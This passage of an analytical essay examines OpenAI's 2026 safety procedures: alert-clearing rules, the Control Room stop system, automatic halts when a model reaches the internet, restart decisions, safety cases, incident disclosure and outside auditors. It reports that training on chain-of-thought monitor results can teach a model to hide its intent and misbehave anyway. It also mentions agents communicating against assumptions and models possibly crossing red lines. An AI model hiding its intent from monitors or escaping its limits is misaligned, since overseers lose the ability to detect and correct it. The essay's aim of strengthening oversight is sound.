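The 30-minute rule resembles the fixed stopping rules that helped the executives in Boulding and colleagues' study, because staff know what to do before they know which project the alert concerns. The rule is also strict, since it requires conclusive proof that an alarm is false.

OpenAI pages researchers along with its safety and security staff. The researchers are often best placed to recognize a false alarm, but they may also lose the most from a pause, as the loan officers did from a downgrade. The announcement describes a joint judgment and does not specify what happens if the teams disagree. The rule would be more robust if any one team's doubt were enough to pause the work.

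False alarms will make the standard harder to maintain. If 100 severe alerts arrive over several months and only two are real, a team that clears every alert without looking would be right 98 percent of the time but miss both breaches. After 50 false alarms in a row, clearing the next one quickly will feel reasonable, and teams may require less evidence to clear an alert "conclusively" than they did in August. OpenAI could check for this by staging test incidents without telling the teams and counting how many they clear by mistake.

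Engineers could also reduce the number of alerts by making the monitor less sensitive. This would be sensible if most of the lost alerts were false, but outsiders would see the same drop in alerts if the monitor had begun to miss real breaches. Someone who does not run the training jobs should therefore approve such changes.

A model's training could distort the measurement as well. OpenAI's monitor relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If training rewards reasoning that shows no sign of misconduct, the model may learn to leave out the signs and misbehave anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes OpenAI's earlier finding that such training "can cause a model to hide its intent." According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,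 said the company had designed its training to minimize this risk. The monitor is most trustworthy if developers do not use its results to train the model.

OpenAI's thresholds for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because the company decides whether its own models have crossed them. In July 2026, outside experts suggested that it might already have passed a red line, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI's finding about Astra came about two weeks later and went against its commercial interest, so the company was not simply avoiding such findings. Still, an outside body that ran the same tests could settle these disputes sooner.

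### The last 35 seconds

OpenAI's control system, Control Room, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, it already covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, and the monitoring system can use it to pause a job directly. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, jobs stop by default.

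The 35-second stop addresses a real problem. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions an alert that failed to produce the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures. But in the summer of 2026, carrying out the decision took up only a small part of the delay. The evaluation ran for about three weeks after the June 27 alert, mostly because nobody had decided to stop it. Under the new rules, an alert may take up to 30 minutes to reach staff, who then have another 30 minutes to clear it, so the 35 seconds may not begin until an hour after the alert.

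Automatic stops would save more time because nobody has to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI now halts training work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This is the strictest form of a stopping rule fixed in advance. Staff don't have to risk their standing by ordering the halt, and they can't make an exception on the day. The rule suits this kind of breach because a model that should have no internet access has either reached the internet or not. An automatic rule would work much less well for deception, because reviewers may disagree about it.

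After either kind of halt, an organization still has to decide when to restart work. OpenAI stopped its evaluations after the July outage but resumed them before it understood what its agents were doing. It was more careful after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it decided separately whether each type of work could safely resume, and gave safety and alignment research priority for the new environments. That is a better process, but OpenAI's August announcement includes no general test for restarting after an alert and does not assign the decision to anyone.

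If the team that owns a paused run can restart it once satisfied, the people with the most to lose from the pause still decide when it ends. The experiments on new decision-makers and McNamara and colleagues' results both support giving that decision to someone else. That person would also need a standard for restarting, such as requiring that the team can reproduce the failure and that the repair holds in new situations.

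### Reviews and safety cases

In OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk, a model moves from research to use by the company's staff and then to outside customers. A review before each move gives the company a chance to stop, which is easier before customers depend on the model.

Berg's study of a mortgage bank suggests that such a review works best when the reviewers have different incentives from the team that built the model. If both groups report to an executive who has promised a launch date, the second approval may add little. The reviews also miss risks that arise during research. The main model in the Hugging Face attack never left research, so a review before staff could use it would have come too late. A team could keep a risky model in research to avoid review, just as a loan officer might keep a borrower at an acceptable rating to avoid one.

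Safety cases could cover this earlier stage, since OpenAI wrote its guidelines for training runs. The guidelines also cover how to investigate misalignment incidents. A developer that has to state why a run is safe must also state its assumptions, for example that agents cannot communicate with one another. The message that OpenAI's responders traced on June 27 would then have contradicted a written claim, and someone would have had to withdraw the claim or explain away the message.

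Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), where products usually change slowly. A model in training keeps changing, so a sound argument about it may be out of date within days. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

A safety case is also an argument for continuing, usually made by people who want to continue. They can choose favorable evidence without writing anything false. Simonson and Staw's weak result for listing advantages and disadvantages suggests that more careful paperwork alone may not change a decision. A safety case would be more useful if it specified the observations that would invalidate it, as a minimum target does. A separate team could then watch for them.

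### Deadlines for bad news

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams, which then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve third parties, will take longer.

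The procedure addresses two causes of escalation. It lets warnings reach reviewers without going through the project's manager, which should reduce structural secrecy. It also makes bad news public, so managers have less reason to continue a failing project to protect their reputation. Delays before disclosure had been long. OpenAI disclosed the earliest of the six incidents, which took place the previous October, about eleven months later.

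Choosing a track, like rating a loan, is a judgment that can be abused. The most embarrassing incidents are likely to be complex and to involve outsiders, as the Hugging Face attack did, so they will often legitimately qualify for the slowest track. OpenAI can publish an early notice before it finishes an investigation, but it has not promised to do so, and legal and security obligations can also delay the details. OpenAI could make the classification harder to abuse by starting the clock when an employee first flags a case, and by publishing how many cases are on each track and how long they have been open.

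Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers overrule them. This helps when a middle manager is the obstacle, but less when senior leaders have made the optimistic commitment themselves. Letting employees appeal to someone outside the company would cover that case. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard exists, so a developer that reports more than its rivals still risks looking less safe.

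### Auditors

An outside auditor has no earlier decision to defend and may be willing to report what employees would not. But to serve the same role as a drug trial's data monitoring committee, auditors would need complete data while a decision is still open, and companies would have to hear their advice before proceeding. An auditor who checks once a year whether a company followed its own procedures could truthfully approve a company whose procedures are too weak.

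Payment is another concern, because a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one if companies can choose and replace their auditors. Even METR, an unpaid investigator, worried about putting companies off, and a firm that depends on companies' fees would have more reason to worry. A public body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, or by fixing auditors' terms so that a company could not dismiss one after a critical report.

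The auditors' task is not yet settled. Under the voluntary agreement, the companies are to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Executives will find it harder to keep a warning to themselves if those standards require auditors to report serious failures to the government as well as to the company. But if the standards let each company define what its auditor examines, a company could satisfy the agreement without having its decision to continue a program reviewed.
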